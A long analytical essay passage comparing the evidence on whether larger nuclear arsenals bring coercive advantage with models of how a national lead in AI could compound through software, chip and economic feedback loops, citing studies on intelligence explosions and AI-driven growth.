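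He tested the idea on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He counted each opposing pair of states twice, once from each side, which gave him 52 observations. The state with more warheads achieved its main goals in 14 of 26 cases (54 percent), and the state with fewer in 4 of 26 (15 percent). The relationship held when he controlled for conventional military strength and for how states end up in nuclear crises. He also found some evidence that the stakes matter.

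In the same issue, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) published a contrary result in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, calling nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". They reasoned that a threat to compel works best when the challenger could seize what it wants or carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons allow neither, because a state cannot use them to occupy a province without ruining it, and using them over a modest dispute would do the user great political damage even if nobody retaliated.

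Their data cover threats by states with and without nuclear weapons between 1918 and 2001. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book extending this work, reports that nuclear-armed states made about 50 of the 210 threats and succeeded with 10, or 20 percent. States without nuclear weapons succeeded 32 percent of the time. When nuclear states threatened countries without nuclear weapons, they succeeded only 16 percent of the time. One of the failures was an American demand on North Vietnam in 1964.

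| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52 observations from 20 crises, 1945–2001 | 210 threats to compel, 1918–2001 |
| Who is in the sample | Nuclear states facing each other | States with and without nuclear weapons |
| Comparison | More warheads against fewer | Some nuclear weapons against none |
| Success rates | 54% against 15% | 20% against 32% |

The two results conflict less than the titles suggest, because Kroenig asks whether having more warheads than another nuclear state helps, while Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether having any nuclear weapons helps a state get its way. Both could be right if nuclear threats rarely work but the state with the larger arsenal more often comes out ahead in the rare crisis between two nuclear powers. Neither study measures safety from attack, the benefit that minimal deterrence is supposed to provide.

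### How much the numbers can show

Both samples are small. Kroenig's 52 observations come from 26 pairs, and the two observations in a pair are not independent, since one side's victory usually means the other's failure. Crises in which several allies faced the same opponent also appear more than once, so the number of separate events is closer to 20 than 52. The United States was the stronger side in many of them. Because it was also richer than the Soviet Union and had more allies, it is hard to isolate the effect of its warheads, even with statistical controls.

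Sechser and Fuhrmann have more cases, but only about 50 threats by nuclear states. With so few, the observed success rate of 20 percent is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 9 to 31 percent. If someone reclassified 6 of the 40 failures as successes, the nuclear states would have the same success rate as the others. The data are therefore better evidence that nuclear weapons bring no large advantage in compellence than that they make threats less effective.

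It can be hard to decide which state was the challenger in a crisis, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known example. The Soviet Union had secretly placed missiles in Cuba, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew them after President Kennedy demanded their removal. If the United States was the challenger, a nuclear state with a much larger arsenal made a successful threat. If the Soviet Union was the challenger, because it moved the missiles, a weaker nuclear state tried to change the situation and failed. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, reports that the political scientist Kyle Beardsley used this crisis to question whether some of their findings rest on arbitrary choices about who the challenger was.

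Even who won the Cuban missile crisis is disputed, because Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Participants also disagreed about how much the American advantage in warheads had contributed. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it had made the outcome fairly safe. In 1982 six of Kennedy's former advisers, including McNamara and Bundy, wrote that the crisis had illustrated the insignificance of nuclear superiority. The United States also had overwhelming conventional forces in the Caribbean and probably cared more than Moscow did about missiles 90 miles from Florida. All of these explanations predict an American success, so the outcome is not evidence for one over another.

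A deeper difficulty is that researchers see only the disputes that become crises. If a state is obviously stronger and more determined, its opponent may give way before anyone issues a threat, and that success never enters the data. The opponents who do receive threats are therefore unusually stubborn. Strong states may also ask for more. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute and weak states 30 percent, and each gets its way half the time. Their success rates are identical, but the strong states gain three times as much on average. The same could be true of nuclear states, and comparing success rates would miss it.

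States also choose whether to build large arsenals, and the reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF point out that ambitious states and those in dangerous neighbourhoods are more likely to do so. If such states pick harder fights, they will fail more often, and nuclear weapons will look less useful than they are.

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps have handled selection badly. They separate threats that grow out of a crisis from threats that take the target by surprise. In a developing crisis, each government can see the other's arsenal and decide whether to stay in, so those who stay are well matched in capability and commitment combined. Because the arsenals have already influenced who stays in, the result depends on how the two sides signal their resolve. A surprised target has made no such calculation, so Downes and Glaser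 expect a state that can do far more nuclear damage than its opponent to have a bargaining advantage. An earlier version, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), found that nuclear compellence succeeded in about 30 percent of cases.

Other scholars have stopped looking for a single effect. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the conflicting findings, which range from no effect to a substantial one, to differences in the logic of nuclear crises. An advantage in warheads should matter more when one side could gain by striking first than when both forces are safe. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev returned to Kroenig's question about relative size in *Survivability Not Superiority*. If they are right, the relevant difference between nuclear states is whether their forces would survive an attack, and the number of warheads is at best a rough proxy for that.

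In the model, Kroenig and Jervis seem to disagree about whether a leader's *D* grows in proportion to deaths. In McNamara's table, doubling the delivered warheads from 400 to 800 raises Soviet deaths by about 40 percent. If *D* rises by the same proportion, a state that would have accepted a 10 percent risk now accepts about 7 percent. That is a modest advantage for the larger arsenal, roughly of the kind Kroenig describes. Jervis would have objected that no leader would fear the larger catastrophe 40 percent more. Twenty crises are too few to tell which description of leaders is better.

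### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

A monopoly is the largest possible lead, and the United States had one in nuclear weapons from August 1945 to August 1949. It had used two of them against Japan, which surrendered within days, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war in the same week contributed. If relative position translated easily into control, we should see it in these four years.

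The United States won few clear concessions from the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Stalin blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and supplied the city by air for almost a year until Stalin lifted the blockade. The Soviet government also rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and sped up its own bomb programme. The Soviets did withdraw from northern Iran in 1946, and Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

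One reason is that the monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. The American stockpile held 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, according to declassified figures. Crews needed days to assemble a bomb, and only a few dozen aircraft could deliver one. In 1949 a committee of senior officers led by General Hubert Harmon assessed the war plan, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The officers estimated that this would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but they did not expect it to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

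Those bombs each yielded roughly 20 kilotons. By the two-thirds rule for blast, 133 of them equal about 10 one-megaton weapons, a tenth of the smallest attack in McNamara's table. The planned attack would have killed about a tenth as many people as the Soviet Union had lost in its war against Germany, which it had won. So although the Soviet Union had no warheads, the United States was still low on the steep part of the damage curve and did not yet have enough warheads to force a determined great power to give in.

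The Soviet army was also a deterrent. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and Soviet divisions in Germany could have occupied much of Western Europe before American bombing had any effect. A few public figures, including Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening Moscow with war before it got the bomb, and some air force officers agreed. Truman's government rejected preventive war, partly because it would have meant killing millions of people in a country that had not attacked the United States and then occupying what was left of it.

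American leaders also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A government that expects its lead to last four more years has less reason to use it at once.

The United States kept a large lead after its nuclear monopoly ended. By the mid-1950s it had over 2,000 warheads against perhaps 200 Soviet ones, and it could probably have destroyed the Soviet Union while suffering far less itself. It still did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, believed that hints of nuclear use had helped to end the Korean War in 1953, but Stalin had died that March, and his successors had their own reasons to want a settlement. The case that superiority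 was valuable is stronger for these years than for the monopoly, because the United States could threaten far more damage, but the clearest gains were still defensive, such as keeping West Berlin.

### Why the superpowers kept building

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, estimates that the American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in 1986. If a few hundred delivered warheads are enough, these numbers need an explanation. There are several, and not all of them count against the idea that the benefit of adding warheads levels off.

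Many of the weapons were meant for military targets rather than cities. The United States promised to defend Western Europe, where it expected Soviet conventional forces to outnumber NATO's, and nuclear weapons were cheaper than divisions. By the early 1970s the United States had about 7,000 of them in Europe, including artillery shells, land mines and bombs for fighter aircraft. They were supposed to destroy tank columns and airfields, and to convince Moscow that a war in Germany would turn nuclear even if an American president hesitated to attack Soviet cities. Payne also makes this case for today's force in *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter*, where he describes the aircraft the United States keeps in Europe as part of a set of limited options that an opponent will find more believable than a threat against its cities.

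Other weapons were for damage limitation, or destroying enemy weapons before they are used so that fewer land on one's own country. By the 1980s the Soviet Union had about 1,400 land-based missiles, and hitting each with two warheads would have meant delivering 2,800. Each side's missiles were targets for the other, so an expansion by one gave the other a reason to expand. Missiles with several warheads made this worse, because one missile could threaten several others.

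McNamara's table shows why damage limitation was both attractive and disappointing. By its figures, cutting an attack from 1,600 delivered warheads to 800 would have saved 24 million lives, and cutting one from 100 to none would have saved 25 million. Any government would want the first cut, but it would still have left 94 million dead, and a leader who knew this would have had no more reason to start a war than before. Only a near-perfect first strike or defence could have restored freedom of action. But for a state that expected war anyway, saving 24 million lives would have mattered a great deal. How useful one thinks a large counterforce arsenal was therefore depends on how likely one thinks war was.

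Domestic politics also enlarged the arsenals. The American army, navy and air force each wanted nuclear weapons and the budgets that came with them. Fears of a "missile gap" helped Kennedy win the presidency in 1960, but by late 1961 American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. In the Soviet Union, competing design bureaus with patrons in the leadership got several similar missiles into production at once. Such pressures can produce tens of thousands of weapons without anyone concluding that they are useful.

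Some recent historians and political scientists think these explanations still concede too much to Jervis and Waltz. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* summarises their claim that states have constantly tried to cancel out their rivals' nuclear advantages and make those rivals' forces less survivable. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that leaders never treated mutual vulnerability as permanent. In their account, a stalemate took a long time to reach and might be reversible, and governments feared that a rival with better sensors or more accurate missiles would escape from it. Brendan Green similarly argues in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that many American officials in the later Cold War doubted that the nuclear balance was stable. He says they competed on quality, seeking more accurate missiles and better ways to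 track submarines, partly because they thought the United States would be better at it.

The evidence that leaders behaved this way is strong. The United States spent heavily on finding Soviet submarines, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to ensure that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. But this behaviour fits more than one theory. The saturation argument also recommends spending to keep one's own weapons survivable, and a government may compete for an advantage that does not exist. Jervis accepted that American policy had ignored the logic of mutual vulnerability, and he thought the policy was mistaken. Refuting him would require showing that the pursuit of superiority brought benefits such as concessions or safety, and the crisis data are too limited to show that.

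The best argument for Lieber, Press and Green is that if one superpower had stopped improving its forces in 1965 while the other carried on, the share of the idle side's forces that could survive an attack might have fallen far enough to matter. In that case, much of the competition produced no visible advantage because each side's efforts offset the other's, not because the efforts were pointless. Fearon gives a more recent example. After the United States left the treaty restricting missile defence, Russia's worries about American defences seem to have led it to develop a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop. Neither country is obviously safer than before, although Russia would say that it has kept the security it had.

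### China's build-up

China's expansion of its small nuclear force is the closest thing to a current test of what a larger arsenal achieves. The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had slightly more than 200 warheads. In December 2025 it put the number in the low 600s through 2024 and said that production had slowed, but still expected more than 1,000 by 2030. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated at least 600 for January 2025, compared with military stockpiles of about 3,700 in the United States and 4,300 in Russia. It also counted about 350 new silos for intercontinental missiles, finished or nearly finished, most of them in three large desert fields that researchers found in satellite images in 2021. China publishes no figures, so the numbers for its arsenal are outside estimates.

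China may be expanding its arsenal to restore a second-strike capability that it fears American forces have eroded. In "The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma" (2023), Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan conclude from Chinese sources that this fear was a main cause, along with concern that the United States might use nuclear weapons in a limited way in a regional war.

The arithmetic is compatible with this. On the survival assumptions that gave China's old force four or five arriving warheads, 120 of 600 warheads would arrive, close to the 124 that McNamara's standard would require. The real number is lower, since many of China's warheads are for missiles that cannot reach the continental United States. If only 5 percent survived, 24 would arrive, and a planner in Beijing who believed that figure would want many more warheads.

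The other explanation is that China wants leverage, above all over Taiwan. An American president might hesitate to defend the island if China could match each step of nuclear escalation. In terms of the auction, China probably already has the higher stake, and a larger force would raise the American *D* as well. On this view, the build-up would protect a conventional attack instead of deterring a nuclear one. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offers a less specific version of this explanation in his 2024 study of the political causes of the build-up. He suggests that Chinese leaders have no precise military plan for the extra warheads, and believe that a larger arsenal will make Washington treat China with more respect.

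The weapons China is building fit more than one of these explanations. Silos are easy to find, but they could still suit a state worried about survival, because attacking 350 of them with two warheads each would use up 700 American warheads, and China could fire the missiles on warning of an attack. Shorter-range missiles that can carry nuclear warheads would be equally useful for threatening American bases during a war over Taiwan and for answering a limited American strike. The size at which China stops expanding its arsenal would be better evidence. A force built to survive should level off once enough warheads would get through, unless American capabilities keep improving, while a force built for status or leverage might keep growing to parity with the United States. The slower production that the Pentagon reported is mild evidence that China is building for survival, but it covers only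 one year.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired during this build-up, on 5 February 2026, with no successor. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump declined and called for a new and better treaty. His government wanted China to be part of any new agreement, but China refused, saying its arsenal was much smaller. The Federation of American Scientists had calculated in 2023 that the United States and Russia could each roughly double their deployed warheads from weapons already in storage.

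Whether the United States needs more warheads depends on what it believes its arsenal must be able to do. It needs no more than it did in 2020 to threaten unacceptable damage to China, because the cities it would target are the same. But it might need 700 more, almost half of the old treaty limit, to be able to destroy China's silos while still targeting Russia's. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress recommended that the United States prepare to enlarge its deployed force because it would soon face two nuclear peers.

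## How a lead in AI could grow by itself

A state that leads in AI might be able to use its AI to extend the lead, whereas warheads do not help a state make more warheads. AI can improve AI software, improve the chips it runs on and help make more of them, and, together with robots, enlarge the economy that pays for the software and chips.

Each of these is a feedback loop, in which the output of one round becomes an input to the next. Feedback loops are common in technology, and most do not keep speeding up. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, but they have needed more and more researchers to keep chips improving at the same rate. A loop speeds up only if the help it provides grows faster than the difficulty of the next step.

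### The three loops

| Loop | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Human and AI researchers, computing power for experiments, data | Methods that make AI more capable, or cheaper to train and run |
| Chips | Human and AI engineers, factories, specialised machines | Faster chips, and more of them |
| Economy | Output that firms and states invest in chips, data, factories and robots | More output to invest |

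The software loop gets the most attention because it needs no new factories. A company can use a better model in its own research almost as soon as it has one, whereas new chips depend on years of construction and manufacturing. For this reason, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's contributors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

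The economic loop already runs inside single firms. More capable models bring in revenue, which buys more chips, which help train more capable models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this effect self-evident, but add that outside investors, rather than customers, still fund most of AI companies' spending. The loop therefore still depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn.

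The loops also reinforce one another. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, growth accelerates when the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1. Alone, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 would fade. If the economic loops added 0.5, because better AI brought in money for more chips and data, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

### A formula for the software loop

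Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the research effort that goes into improving it. Economists who study innovation often assume that

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use this form for technology as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress, but researchers duplicate each other's work, so economists usually put λ below 1. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve.

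While humans do the research, steady progress requires companies to keep hiring. Once AI does the research, a company can add researchers by improving its software. If it makes its AI run on half the computing power, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. A model generates very roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that the AI matches expert researchers, costs no more to run than today's models, and does nothing but research.

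If AI does all the research, *E* is proportional to *A*, and the formula becomes

growth rate of *A* = *c′* × *A*^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates only when the ratio *r* = λ/β is larger than 1. If λ is 0.7 and β is 1, *r* is 0.7, and each doubling of *A* takes about 23 percent longer than the one before. Progress then slows even though AI is doing all the work. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time.

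The value of *r* also determines what happens to a lead. If a leader and a follower have equal numbers of chips and learn nothing from each other, both move along the same curve, and the follower stays the same number of months behind. The ratio between them shrinks if *r* is below 1, because the leader slows down first, and grows if *r* is above 1, because the leader speeds up first.

### Estimates of *r*

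Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* in 2025 from historical data on three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lay between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. The 90 percent ranges were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, so in those areas the data are also compatible with a loop that fades.

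Chan and colleagues calculate the effect of the central estimates, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three areas. Each doubling of *A* would raise the growth rate by 31 percent, so the next doubling would take about 76 percent as long. They start from an estimate that software improvements alone currently double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take five weeks.

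An average λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, whereas most models in this literature rule out values above 1. If we keep the same *r* but set λ to 1, progress still accelerates, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

By Chan and colleagues' numbers, a leader whose software is twice as good as the follower's is 4.5 months ahead. About 13 months later, the leader's software would have improved another 256-fold and would be almost 30 times as good as the follower's, though the follower would still be 4.5 months behind. This holds only if *r* is about 1.4 and stays there.

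Chan and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, a crude proxy. Computing power was also growing quickly at the time, so they may have credited software with gains that came from more chips. If so, *r* would be lower in a loop with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training run, and counting them could raise *r*. Physical limits must eventually bring *r* below 1, but nobody knows how far software can improve before that.

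The assumption that *E* grows in proportion to *A* is also open to question, because it implies that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace an excellent one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the assumption held, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli thinks this implausible and models two kinds of improvement separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks.

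Neither kind of improvement can make up for a lack of the other. With the values Tadepalli uses, an AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, however little computing power it needed, because humans would still have to do the other half. An AI that could do 90 percent of the tasks could raise output up to about 370-fold, but only with enough chips to run it. If the chips supplied only nine times as much labour as the human staff, output could rise at most tenfold.

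In this model, efficiency and capability each have their own *r*, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In repeated random draws of the uncertain inputs, growth accelerated without end 49 percent of the time. Published estimates of how quickly efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten, and this input affects the result more than all the others combined. Growth accelerated without end in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

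The 49 percent figure counts any value above 1. By Tadepalli's formula, at 1.07 accumulated research would have to grow more than a hundred-trillion-fold before progress became ten times as fast. At the 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use, it would have to grow about 400-fold. A value just over 1 therefore meets the definition of an explosion but would make very little difference to a race between states.

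### Whether chips would hold the software loop back

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If each idea needs a large experiment, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power.

Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. Whitfill and Wu compared this change with how much computing power OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee, using 27 yearly observations. The more firms shift towards an input as it gets cheaper, the better it substitutes for the other. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that a 1 percent rise in salaries relative to the price of computing went with 2.58 percent more computing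 power per employee. Any value above 1 makes computing power and researchers substitutes, in which case an explosion requires only that λ exceed β.

They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the largest current models, which have become more expensive to run as models have grown. The elasticity came out at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra researchers would then achieve nothing without extra experiments, and the software loop could not keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips unless ideas got easier to find as software improved. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

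Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and their data are not enough to tell. They had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was one third of training computing power at every firm in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but a ratio that changed over time would distort both results.

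Later work has not settled the question. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate to some extent from very small experiments, and AI might learn to do it better. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that some advances help mainly very large models. They estimated that algorithms for the first stage of training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones.

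In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme version of this. Suppose capability is *T* × min(*A*, *T*), where *T* is training computing power, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, and min picks the smaller of the two. With *T* at 10, better algorithms raise capability until *A* reaches 10, and capability then stops at 100. Only more chips can raise it further, and doubling *T* raises the maximum to 400. If this is close to the truth, a state would need more chips than its rival to turn a small software lead into a large one.

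### How long it takes to go round the loop

With Chan and colleagues' numbers, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 19 months in total. Taken literally, the formula therefore implies that the graph of *A* has a vertical asymptote at month 19, where *A* becomes infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, but thinks it is worth asking what the formula gets wrong.

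He answers that the formula treats improvement as continuous, when in fact it comes in rounds. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and each round adds *A*² to it. Over five rounds, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If every round takes six months, this takes two and a half years. The growth is far faster than exponential, but *A* is finite at every date. If *A* instead grew continuously at a rate of *A*² per six months, it would reach infinity after six months.

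A vertical asymptote requires the rounds to get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model of the chip loop by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research. Suppose that AI does all the work of improving chips, and that doubling chip speed doubles the AI's speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In reality, the time it takes to build and equip a factory would soon limit how short the doublings could get.

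Ord expects something similar in every loop. By his account, designing a successor to the most advanced method of printing circuits on chips could take decades, a better training process takes months, and some changes to the software around a model take seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the whole, and he thinks the slower ones are very unlikely to become arbitrarily short. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can currently take three months or more, although companies can keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch.

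Ord therefore sketches several phases of progress. It starts at its human-driven pace, speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, and settles at a much faster but steady exponential rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter. Eventually it flattens as the software approaches some ceiling. The middle phases could still be dangerous, because if AI simply made research ten times as fast, a year would bring a decade of progress.

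On such a path the ratio between leader and follower would grow only up to a limit. If capability used to double every year, a six-month lead would make the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Once both were progressing ten times as fast, the same six months would make the leader 32 times as capable, and the ratio would stay there while growth was exponential. If both then approached the same ceiling, the follower would catch up. But Ord notes that an explosion might stall well short of any fundamental limit because of flaws in the system that started it, so two states might end up at different levels.

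He also doubts that anyone could recognise an explosion from early data, because the long-run outcome depends on the whole curve. Growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued it would never reach a vertical asymptote. A government might therefore see a rival's progress speeding up without knowing whether the lead would reach 3 times or 300 times.

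### When a bigger economy grows faster

Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, applied the same reasoning to whole economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He published the post, which he calls speculative, with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Today rich economies grow roughly exponentially, so if the United States and Britain grow at the same rate, the American economy stays about eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger.

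In his simplest version, the growth rate of an economy is proportional to its size *Y*. Starting from *Y*₀, the size after *t* years is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. The table shows two economies that start at 10 and 8, with *k* = 0.005.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
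| 0 | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 20 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 10% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 19 | 200 | 33.3 | 6 | 100% | 16.7% |

The follower is five years behind throughout. The leader's economy reaches 40 in year 15 and 200 in year 19, and the follower's reaches those sizes in years 20 and 24. But the leader's economy goes from 1.25 times the size of the follower's to 6 times, and the ratio would keep rising until year 20, when the formula breaks down because it makes the leader's economy infinite.

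The gap widens mostly in the last few years, when growth is faster than any country has ever managed. If something limited growth to 20 percent a year, the leader would reach the limit in year 15 and the follower in year 20, and the ratio would settle at about 2.7. Davidson acknowledges that his argument needs output to double at least every couple of years. He thinks output might double in weeks at the limits of technology, but he notes that most economists do not expect advanced AI to speed up growth much.

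MacAskill and Moorhouse are closer to Davidson. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* they calculate that a decade of rapidly growing AI research effort could raise productivity about fiftyfold, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. Their formula for technology, like the one for software, is untested at anything close to such speeds.

### Davidson's trade objection

Davidson's first objection to his own simple version is that countries trade. If two countries trade extensively, the growth of each depends on their combined size, so the biggest trading bloc, not the biggest country, should grow fastest. Suppose the follower in the table, with an economy of 8, trades freely with other countries whose economies add up to 4. Their bloc starts at 12 and reaches 120 by year 15, while the leader, growing alone, reaches 40. A leader with less than half of world output would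 grow more slowly than the other countries if they all traded with one another.

Davidson's condition is that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but he thinks the country that leads in AI could still exceed half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. Multiplying 25 percent by eight would give more than all of world output, so he presumably multiplied the odds, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives 73 percent. The industrial revolution is only one case, and Britain's rise took generations. The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output, so they could meet the condition as a coalition without such a rise.

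A country with over half of world output would still depend on others, since no country makes advanced chips entirely on its own. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave the shares unchanged. He suggests that a leader could also separate its economy gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms. But the shares stay the same only if both sides lose the same fraction of their output. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of its output while the others lost one third, it would have 20 percent of the original world total and they would have about 27, so the leader would no longer have the majority it needed.

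A bloc might also break up. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, and people who foresee this may prefer not to form the bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single government could prevent its own country from splitting. He regards the spread of technology to followers as the most serious obstacle to outgrowing the world, and concludes that a leader could probably do so only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent that spread.

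Davidson considers it less likely, though possible, that one company could outgrow the world. In his example, a company that alone has the best AI acquires a trillion dollars of factories and robots, then has nine months before others catch up. The rest of the world has about 400 trillion dollars of physical capital. To overtake it in those nine months, the company's capital would have to double every month, reaching 512 trillion dollars. But Davidson estimates that soon after human-level AI, physical capital would double about once a year.

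Davidson thinks a country that was far ahead might be able to make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all its rivals combined. Without a step like this, followers would eventually catch up as the leader ran out of technology to discover.

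### What the AI companies report

The best information about the software loop comes from the companies that run it, and they measure themselves. Chan and colleagues report two of Anthropic's figures. The share of its approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. If AI did 26 percent of the old workload instantly, and the staff spent all the time saved on the rest, output would rise by about 35 percent.

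Cunningham and colleagues collect other self-reported figures. Anthropic says that the lines of code its engineers add each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also says that in April 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64 percent of the time. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. This figure shows how much AI the company uses in its research, which is an expense as well as a sign that the AI is useful.

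Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers in 2026, and they put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. These figures are also self-reported, although METR has no product to sell. A 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR found that AI made experienced programmers less productive, but the study tested models from early 2025, which are now well out of date.

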